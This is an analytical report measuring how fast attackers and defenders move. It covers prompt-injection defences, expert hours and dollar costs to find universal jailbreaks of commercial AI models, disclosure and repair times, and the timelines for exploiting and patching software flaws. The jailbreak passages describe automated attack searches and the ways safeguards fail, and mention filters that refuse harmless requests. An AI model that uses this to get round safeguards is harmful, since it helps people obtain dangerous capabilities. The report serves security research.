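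*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that requires far more computation. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against many defending models that were learning at the same time. The training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage for one of the company's production models. OpenAI had also used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training each production model since GPT-5.2. Such an attacker can produce a new attack quickly, but developing a new generation of the attacker requires a major training run.

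In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at different points in training and tested them against each other, as in the grid. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, which suggests escalation rather than cycling. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on.

On scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red had a higher average success rate than the human participants. This is consistent with the earlier result in which people beat the search, because Nasr and colleagues counted a human success if anyone in the crowd succeeded, while Wallace and colleagues compared averages.

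OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Its resistance to prompt injection depends greatly on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Injections that people wrote for the 2025 competition | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in a copy of that competition | under 4% |
| GPT-Red attacks and task types left out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

The first test is static, since the participants wrote their attacks for earlier models. The second is adaptive, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker, so an unfamiliar attacker of equal skill might do better. The third includes attacks that the researchers had set aside because they were unusually strong, so its attack success rates are higher than a typical attacker would achieve.

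### Whether any gains lasted

Arguably, many of the defences in this record were never real defences, and counting them as generations overstates how active defenders were. Measuring effective generation time wouldn't solve this, because it means testing a new defence against an old attack, and MELON and PIGuard both stopped every old attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only testing with an attack designed for the new defence shows how little of that improvement remains.

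The argument is convincing for defences that only change the prompt, because Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with and without them. It is less convincing for filters, because PIGuard stopped 29% of adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised the median number of queries from 13 to at least 46. The search also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which many real attackers wouldn't receive. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

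Adversarial training has produced lasting gains. At each training step, an attack searches for the most damaging small change to an image, and the classifier learns to label the changed image correctly. The attack adapts as the classifier improves. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of Meta-SecAlign and similar defences to training on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance.

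RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. It uses a standard set of four attacks, which search for changes to each image that make the classifier mislabel it. In its largest category, the classifiers sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, and an attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A model from 2019 labels 59.5% of the images correctly under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2023 model at 70.7%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 models from the ranking, none newer than 2024, and the best of them reaches 75.3%. Accuracy under attack rose by about 16 percentage points in roughly five years.

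Some of the best model's errors under attack are on images it would mislabel anyway. It labels 93.6% of images correctly without an attack, and the attacks cause it to mislabel about a fifth of those.

These gains come with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of them correctly, 5.9 points more than the most robust model. Bunzel found that robust models score an average of 7.6 points lower than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On a harder collection with 100 classes, the average gap is 17.5 points, and the robust models label only 32% of images correctly under attack.

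*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training doesn't protect against kinds of input change that weren't used in training, and that it works less well as models grow. RobustBench also runs the same attacks on every entry, so a model with an unusual design might do worse against an attack written specifically for it.

Wallace and colleagues also found that language-model defenders became more robust when they trained against a learning attacker than when they trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could query the defender and revise its attempts.

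### Which results get published

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among those cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy, or 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. The ratio was 2.1 in security journals and conferences and 1.12 in AI ones. The gap was widest from 2017 to 2022. Zhang attributes the apparent narrowing since then to the time it takes for surveys to cite recent work.

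The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends a lot on which surveys are included. One survey of attacks on models whose internals are hidden cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one of mathematically guaranteed defences cites 19 and 162. Together, the 16 surveys cite 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper, with papers cited by several surveys counted more than once. The ratio falls to 1.10 without the survey of attacks on hidden models and rises to 1.92 without the survey of guaranteed defences. Zhang also acknowledges that companies may use defences that they never publish.

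Zhang explains the surplus of attack papers by noting that an attack paper needs to show only one failure, often under favourable conditions, while readers expect a defence to hold up across many models and attackers. The surplus doesn't mean that attackers are faster. But because an attack paper has to show a failure, unsuccessful attacks are hard to publish, and this affects any estimate of timing. If researchers attack 20 defences, break 12 and publish only those 12, the published success rate is 100% instead of 60%, and the average time to a break leaves out the eight defences that held.

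The choice of defences to test can have a similar effect. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which an agent plans all its actions before reading any outside material. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a defence was certain to fail because nothing in the material could change the plan. They point out that these defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. They broke all 12 defences they tested, but this result still applies only to the kinds they chose.

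## Time and cost to break deployed AI safeguards

A commercial AI model usually has several layers of defence. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters check what users ask and what the model answers. Outsiders can't save copies of these layers, so they can't test old defences against new attacks. Instead, experts try to break the current version and record how long it takes.

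Attackers usually look for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it was trained to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for their developers, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. All of these systems therefore have an effectiveness of 0 against an expert with unlimited time. Their scores differ only if the attacker's time is limited. For example, a system that takes an expert seven hours to jailbreak has an effectiveness of 1 if the expert gives up after six hours, and 0 if the expert continues for eight.

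### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI compared two leading systems that came out six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and over seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The two times measure different kinds of work. An attack that was already public broke the first system, so the 10 minutes covers only finding and applying it. For the second, the expert had to invent a new attack. If the public attack had taken five hours to invent, the ratio of invention times would be 1.4 instead of 40.

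The ratio of 40 still fairly compares the time an attacker would have needed to break each system then, since a real attacker would also have used the public method. But the ratio could shrink if someone published the second jailbreak, because other people might then be able to apply it in minutes until the developer fixed the system.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between 10 minutes and seven hours. If an expert had the same chance of success in every hour of work, times would vary widely even for equally strong safeguards. Even then, the second of two such systems would take at least 40 times as long as the first in only 1 of 41 comparisons. The exact ratio is uncertain because rounding matters more when a time is so short. If the 10 minutes was rounded from anything between 5 and 15, seven hours is between 28 and 84 times as long.

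The attackers were also improving. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team (its simulated attackers), says the team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress. The seven-hour figure therefore reflects both a new defence and a more capable attacker. If the team had become twice as fast in those six months, it would have needed 14 hours at its earlier skill level, and the ratio would be 84. This error and the one from the public attack bias the ratio in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

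Expert time also doesn't count automated work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts testing a chatbot that had refused a request about anthrax. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. As more of this work is automated, expert hours can fall even if the safeguards stay the same. Davies calls the time taken to break safeguards a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

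### Other providers and other requests

Davies and the press have given further times:

| What the experts attacked | Expert time |
|---|---|
| Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| Recent systems from different providers | about 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
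| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in May 2026, hacking | about 6 hours |

The effort needed to break safeguards varies by a factor of ten between recent systems from different providers, and by a factor of 30 between different requests to one model. UK AISI describes the two systems in its main comparison only as leading ones, so they may come from different developers. If so, part of the fortyfold increase could be a difference between companies instead of progress over time.

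If the time to break a system grew fortyfold every six months, it would double about every five weeks. Six months after the seven-hour result, a break would take around 280 hours, or seven working weeks. The May 2026 result was six hours, but it concerns hacking, and developers have put much of their effort into biological misuse, so it doesn't directly test the trend. Someone who wanted to show progress could instead compare the six hours with the 10 minutes for "other harmful requests" and report a 36-fold increase. UK AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the systems and the requests.

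The Decoder identifies the model that was jailbroken in six hours as GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

New models don't necessarily bring better safeguards, so an analyst shouldn't count every model release as a defence generation. UK AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2$ = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' deliberate investment in filters and training, rather than to smarter models recognising misuse, as he had heard people predict. A company can make that investment between model releases, or release a new model without it.

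### The price of a jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, instead automated the attacks and estimated their cost in dollars for four models. The researchers split known jailbreaks into basic building blocks, and a program recombined these into a vast range of attacks. They then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts covering chemical, biological, cyber and other threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on over 75% of the harmful requests about one type of threat. The cost estimate for each model is the amount an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal attack.

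| Model | Estimated cost to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 (none found) |

Running the same attacks on every model avoids several problems with measuring expert hours. The results aren't affected by experts improving between tests, or by an attack being public for only one model. The gap of at least 240 times between the first and last rows is therefore better evidence of how much the safeguards differ than the fortyfold gap in expert time.

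The two highest figures are minimum values, like the censored waiting times of defences that nobody has broken yet. A simple model shows what determines them. If each candidate attack costs $c$ dollars to test and a share $p$ of candidates are universal jailbreaks, a random search costs on average

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{c}{p}.$$

If each test costs $c$ and a fraction $p$ of candidate attacks work, finding one that works costs $c/p$ on average, or $50 when a test costs $0.50 and one candidate in 100 works. After $n$ tests with no success, $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so the expected cost is at least about $nc/3$, a third of what the testers spent. Doubling the testing budget and still finding nothing would double this minimum, even though the model's defences had not changed. An analyst who compares two editions of such a ranking has to check whether a higher minimum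 comes from stronger safeguards or from more testing.

Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to security. If a developer halves what it charges per query, finding a jailbreak gets cheaper too.

The leaderboard's estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort. Its researchers say that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, which would cut the cost to a tenth under the formula above. They also withheld some attacks. Many of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, so "over $14,000" is the cost of searching through combinations of known methods. Someone who invents a new method might spend much less.

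UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, a tenth of the leaderboard's minimum. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks before release, so FAR.AI may have tested a version with stronger safeguards. Still, UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

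Defenders also search for jailbreaks. OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It could use far more computation than most attackers and fix any jailbreak it found before anyone else used it. But experts at UK AISI still found jailbreaks, which suggests that the amount of computation is a poor measure of how thorough a search is.

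Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses a third unit, the chance that one attempt succeeds. In late 2026, for requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 50 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra and 12 against Neon. They probably aren't, because some attacks may work nearly every time and others never, and an attacker who finds a good one can reuse it. A break here means getting one harmful answer, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

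An attacker who will accept a dangerous answer from any model can choose the one that costs least to break. Raising the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 from $14,000 to $100,000 wouldn't stop an attacker who could get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58. The increase would matter only if Grok 4.5 and other less protected models couldn't provide that help.

### From report to repair

How long a jailbreak stays useful depends on the defender. Suppose an attacker takes $F$ days to find a jailbreak, the developer takes $R$ days to repair it, and the attacker then starts looking for the next one. The attacker has a working jailbreak for a share $R/(F+R)$ of the time:

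| Days to find a jailbreak | Repair takes 7 days | Repair takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 7 | 50% | 13% |
| 63 | 10% | 2% |

If repairs take a week, increasing the time to break from 10 minutes to seven hours (about one working day) lowers the share of time that attackers have a working jailbreak only from nearly 100% to 88%. Cutting the repair time to a day would help more. The true shares are probably higher, because an attacker can search for the next jailbreak while the current one still works. Malicious attackers also don't report what they find, so the developer has to notice the attack before it can start a repair.

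Public data on $R$ are scarce, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for one repair. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's model on 26 October. It found that a version without the outer filters rarely refused requests about evading screening, and reported this on 30 October. SecureBio received new versions on 6 November. If these contained the repair, the repair took at most seven days. After the repair, the model refused every request in that test, and OpenAI released it on 17 November.

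This was an easy case because the problem was a missing refusal, and OpenAI didn't have to work out how a clever attack had succeeded. The versions with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the repair restored a second layer of protection and would not have changed the result of an attack on the finished product.

Other repairs have a known start date but no confirmed end date. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after UK AISI reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. An analyst could date this repair to the first update or the last, or treat it as unconfirmed.

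*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in October 2025. When the article appeared the following August, at least nine months later, the company had sent only an automated reply. It may have repaired the flaw without saying so.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (who runs FAR.AI) want an independent organisation to publish each model's time to repair. Developers set their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing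 but lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

These rules also limit what a bounty can show about the strength of a safeguard. If nobody claims a prize, the model may be hard to break, or the people who could break it may have refused to sign the required agreements. The agreements may also prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, and that company could then take much longer to repair it.

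### Retraining against a known jailbreak

How quickly developers can fix jailbreaks is disputed. Google has argued that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. These methods retrain a filter on the examples, which is much quicker than retraining the model.

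According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the US Commerce Department responded with export controls. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the government's action shut down access within days of launch, and they call the jailbreak narrow and "alleged". Anthropic later restored access to the model with a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the researchers' method.

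The 99% is a static score, so it doesn't show how long an expert would need to get around the filter. The same was true of the scores for the research defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Even the known method might still be usable. If the filter blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless the company closed the account first.

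Stricter filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic says its filters block some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A measure of the repair's impact should therefore count the programmers and security staff whose requests the filter now refuses.

Repairs to safeguards can also weaken as developers release new models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests, which check whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing still fail. OpenAI reports that this model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the documentation for the next models, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions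 in jailbreak resistance". The 2004 release of SpamAssassin had likewise become worse at something an older version did well.

### Models that nobody can repair

This assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it privately. UK AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and that users can switch off any separate filters. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

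In the formula above, $R$ is then infinite, and the share of time with a working jailbreak approaches 100%, however long the first break took. A second generation of the defence may exist, but attackers can choose to attack the first. They need to spend expert time only once on such a model, whereas they have to spend it again after each repair to a hosted model.

This also limits how long safeguards on hosted models can keep a capability out of reach. UK AISI cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If the gap stays the same, a capability that a company protects perfectly today will be available without effective protection in well under a year. UK AISI still sees value in the delay because it gives defenders time to prepare. It also cites early evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can keep a model from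 learning dangerous skills. This protection wouldn't depend on refusals or filters, but UK AISI considers it unclear how well it works in practice.

### Weighting jailbreaks by severity

So far, every jailbreak has counted the same, whether it produces a list of well-known hacking tools or a working attack on a power station. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. It grades each jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how wide its scope is, and how easy it is to deploy. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws.

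Anthropic had published a draft scale with similar criteria that summer, after discussions with industry partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and combines four scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many kinds of target and task it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack
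- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is at level 0, whatever its other scores. For any other jailbreak, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise that level, for example if a repair is unlikely soon, but may not lower it.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so averaging the level numbers would understate the worst cases. An analyst could instead give level 1 a weight of 1 and multiply by a constant $k$ for each further level. In this invented example, a developer receives reports over two quarters:

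| | Level 1 reports | Level 4 reports | Plain count | Weighted, $k = 3$ | Weighted, $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second quarter | 2 | 1 | 3 | 29 | 127 |

The count falls by 70%, but the weighted total rises by a factor of 3 or 13, depending on $k$. Both values of $k$ fit the phrase "several times", so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Multiplying each weight by the number of days until repair would also account for the defender's speed.

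A jailbreak's severity also depends on its date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe when the flaw became public in December 2021, if no other tool could have found it then. The same output today would be at level 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Applying today's ratings to old jailbreaks would therefore underestimate the damage they could have done when they were new.

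The scale is awkward to combine with the measures of time and cost because its last two criteria overlap with them. A method that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0 for discoverability, while one that is already public gets the highest score. Dividing severity by the cost of finding a jailbreak would therefore count the same difficulty twice. A cleaner way to rank jailbreaks by expected harm is to take only capability gain and breadth from the scale and use measured hours or dollars for the rest.

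## How fast the race runs over software flaws and phishing

The race over software flaws has better-dated records than most security contests, because software makers, government agencies and security companies publish the dates of patches, warnings and attacks. But recent figures for how long attackers take to exploit a flaw range from minus seven days to 80 days. The figures differ mostly because companies measure the time between different events and count different flaws.

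### The clocks in a flaw's life

Someone discovers a software flaw, and someone discloses it to the public. The maker releases a patch, and organisations install it. At some point in this sequence, someone writes an exploit and attackers begin to use it. Most publicly known flaws also get an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue, and analysts often use the entry's publication date as a stand-in for the disclosure date.

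These events have no fixed order. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* examined the 473 flaws with evidence of real attacks, out of more than 18,000 added to the catalogue in 2019. In the most common sequence, which only 16% of the 473 followed, someone reserved a catalogue number, the maker released a patch, scanning tools became able to detect the flaw, the catalogue entry was published, and then attackers exploited the flaw. For more than half of the 473, exploit code was available before the catalogue entry was published.

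The catalogue date can also be far from the date a flaw became public. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) gives the example of a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 but has a catalogue number from 1999. Even a gap of a few days can change the result. Suppose a flaw becomes public on 1 March, attackers first use it on 6 March and its entry appears on 11 March. The time to exploit is five days counted from disclosure, but minus five counted from the entry. An analyst who used the entry date would wrongly conclude that attackers knew about the flaw before the public did.

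Errors like this may be one reason counts of zero-days differ so much. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch exists, though some databases use disclosure as the cutoff instead. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 78 for 2024 in *Look What You Made Us Patch*. For the same year, Jericho, who works on the commercial database VulnDB, reports 89 in that database and 320 on the Zero Day Clock website.

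### From 63 days to minus seven

The best-known series comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. It counts from the release of the patch to the first known exploitation and takes the mean. Pernet, in *Threat Actors Are Exploiting Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, gives the values up to 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives the last two:

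| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the last figure to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists. That may be true, but a negative mean doesn't establish it. Here are two invented years with ten exploited flaws each:

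| | Exploited before the patch | Exploited after the patch | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 flaws, each 75 days before | 8 flaws, each 10 days after | −7 | +10 |
| Second year | 7 flaws, each 20 days before | 3 flaws, 20, 20 and 30 days after | −7 | −20 |

Organisations that patched within nine days would have escaped eight of the ten attacks in the first year and three in the second. The mean is the same in both years, so a defender needs to know the share of zero-days and the typical delay for the other flaws (n-days), or at least the median.

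Mandiant's published figures for 2023 make it possible to separate the two groups. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws were zero-days and 41 were n-days, so 2023 looked more like the second invented year. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that attackers first exploited 12% of the n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, and that only two took longer than six months. The median n-day was therefore first exploited between a week and a month after the patch. Using the midpoint of each interval gives an average of roughly eight weeks for the n-days. For all 138 flaws to average five days, attackers must have first exploited the zero-days an average of about 17 days before the patch.

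These figures are rough and assume that the published mean covers every flaw, but they help explain the fall from 32 days to five. The share of zero-days rose from 62% to 70%, which would lower the mean by only about six days if both group averages were held at their 2023 values. Most of the drop must have come from earlier exploitation within the groups, or from a change in which flaws Mandiant could date.

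The dates are a weakness. CPO Magazine notes that investigators often report first exploitation only to the nearest month or quarter. That uncertainty is much larger than the six days between the 2024 and 2025 means. Charrier and colleagues describe attacks on Oracle's business software that began by 9 August 2025, weeks before the patch, with suspicious activity from 10 July. Counting from 10 July instead of 9 August makes that flaw's time to exploit 30 days more negative. Better investigation can also lower the average by finding earlier traces of attacks, even if the attackers did nothing differently.

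A steady rise in zero-days does not explain the falling mean either. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

For n-days, the pace depends a lot on how hard the flaw is to exploit. Pernet describes two from 2023. One, in a payments plugin for the website software WordPress, was easy to attack. It became public in March, and technical details followed more than three months later. Attacks began soon after a reliable exploit appeared and reached 1.3 million in one day. The other, in Fortinet's network equipment, was harder to attack. People published exploit code within two days, but the first known attack came four months after disclosure.

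The time until exploit code is published is a separate measure of pace. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws over six years. The median time until an exploit appeared was two days, but the mean was 91 because a minority appeared very late. In Mandiant's data, very early attacks pull the mean down instead.

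### Whether attackers exploit 28.3% of flaws within a day

*2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025), written for the security company VulnCheck, reported that attackers had exploited 28.3% of vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. CyberScoop's *VulnCheck spotted 159 actively exploited vulnerabilities in first few months of 2025* (2025) described this in April 2025 as nearly a third, and the exact figure has circulated widely since.

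Garrity counted only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Evidence of exploitation first became public for 159 flaws that quarter, and for 45 of them (28.3%) it appeared no later than a day after the CVE entry. The confusion began with Garrity's introduction, which refers to 28.3% "of vulnerabilities", although the list of findings below it uses the right denominator.

A figure for all flaws is possible for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 newly exploited flaws and puts them at 1.4% of the number of CVE entries published in that period. Attackers exploited 23.4% of the 495 by the day of publication, so the share of all new flaws is about

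$$0.234 \times 0.014 \approx 0.0033,$$

or one in 300.

The "within a day" category includes both flaws that attackers exploited soon after reading an announcement and zero-days, which they were using before anyone announced them. Garrity's dates are when evidence of exploitation became public, and the attacks themselves may have started much earlier.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that, of the quarter's remaining flaws, attackers exploited 14 within a month of publication and another 45 within a year. That leaves more than 50 whose exploitation came to light over a year after publication.

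The share exploited by publication day has since gone up and down. It was 23.6% in 2024 and 32.1% in the first half of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Third of Exploited Vulnerabilities Weaponized Within a Day of Disclosure* (2025). *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 28.96% of 884 flaws for the whole of 2025. If the first half's count has not been revised, the second half's share was about 26%.

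### Why the median fell from 120 days to 80

VulnCheck also reports that the median time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and concludes that attackers seem to be exploiting flaws faster. The full distribution suggests something else:

| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
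|---|---|---|
| Under a day, or before publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| Over 2 years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

The share of flaws exploited within a month hardly changed, at 38.0% and 38.6%, but the share more than two years old fell. The median dropped largely because fewer old flaws joined the list, which could happen if attackers lost interest in them or if researchers had already worked through the backlog.

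Long-run charts have a bigger version of this problem. The Zero Day Clock shows the time to exploit falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days in 2026. Jericho points out that hardly anyone kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018 (VulnCheck didn't exist until 2021), and that the site defines time to exploit in two incompatible ways, ending either with an attack or with the availability of an exploit. A 2018 attack that nobody recorded until 2021 looks three years slower than it was. Delays for recent flaws look too short, because the record ends before slower attacks can appear in it (censoring). A flaw published in 2025, for example, can't yet have a recorded delay of 2.3 years. If the chart groups flaws by year of publication, both biases make the line slope downwards.

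Another measure, from the security company Rapid7 (2026), is the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. It depends partly on how fast CISA works, and Jericho notes that the catalogue records when CISA added a flaw but not when attackers first used it.

### How long organisations take to patch

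Verizon's annual breach report provides the most widely used figures for defenders. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and, for the first time in 19 years, ranked software flaws as attackers' most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords. CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The organisations studied, more than 13,000 in all, had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%.

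If organisations never finished fixing 74% of the flaws, the median wait across all flaws can't be 43 days, because fewer than half the waits had ended. The 43-day figure presumably covers only completed repairs. If so, the wait for a typical flaw is longer, and nobody knows by how much. The Cyentia Institute, which has worked with 3.6 billion observations of flaws on computers, likewise warns that one can usually only estimate the average time to repair.

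*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which describes the data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, gives a median of nine days between the detection of a flaw on a machine and its repair on that machine. An organisation can take much longer to repair all its machines. If it patches nine of its ten computers by day nine and the last on day 43, the median is nine days or less, but the organisation took 43 days to finish, and an attacker may need only the last machine.

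Qualys also drew survival curves, which include machines not yet patched. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines were still unpatched in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% stay unpatched for much longer.

Defenders made nearly 60% more repairs within four weeks in 2025 than in 2024, but they closed a smaller share of cases because the number of cases (one flaw on one machine) grew faster, from 296 million to 527 million. Multiplying these totals by the shares closed within four weeks gives about 216 million repairs in 2024 and 343 million in 2025. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines.

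Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports that defenders were slower than attackers on 88% of 52 prominent flaws. This comparison needs care, partly because Qualys sells automated patching. Attackers had working exploits for half of the flaws before the public knew about them, so defenders had almost no chance with those. On the other 26, defenders were slower about 20 times and faster about six. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers exploited.

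A 2026 CISA directive calls for patching the riskiest flaws in as little as three days. Cutting patching time from 43 days to three would help most with n-days, since defenders had between one and four weeks to patch the median one in 2023. For a flaw that attackers exploited 17 days before its patch, the same change would shorten exposure from 60 days to 20.

Much of the delay comes from distributing and installing patches rather than writing them. Fred Raynal, who runs the security company Quarkslab, told Pernet that updating 10,000 systems takes days of organisation even if the patch is ready. A fix for Android phones passes from Google to chip makers, then phone makers and sometimes network operators, so phones often have flaws that are six months old. Some medical device makers void the warranty if a hospital installs patches itself. An energy company may reasonably risk an attack rather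 than install a patch that might cause a blackout.

### Whether AI has changed the clocks

AI could shorten the time it takes to find a flaw, write an exploit or write a patch, and in controlled tests it can do all three. For example, agents tested by Heldt and colleagues wrote both exploits and patches. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. But a patch is useful only once organisations install it, and these tests did not include that step.

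The clearest results outside the laboratory concern finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, and in May it reported 23,019 findings by its model Claude. VulnCheck could trace only 126 of these to published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those 126. Across two lists of flaws found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for flaws in general.

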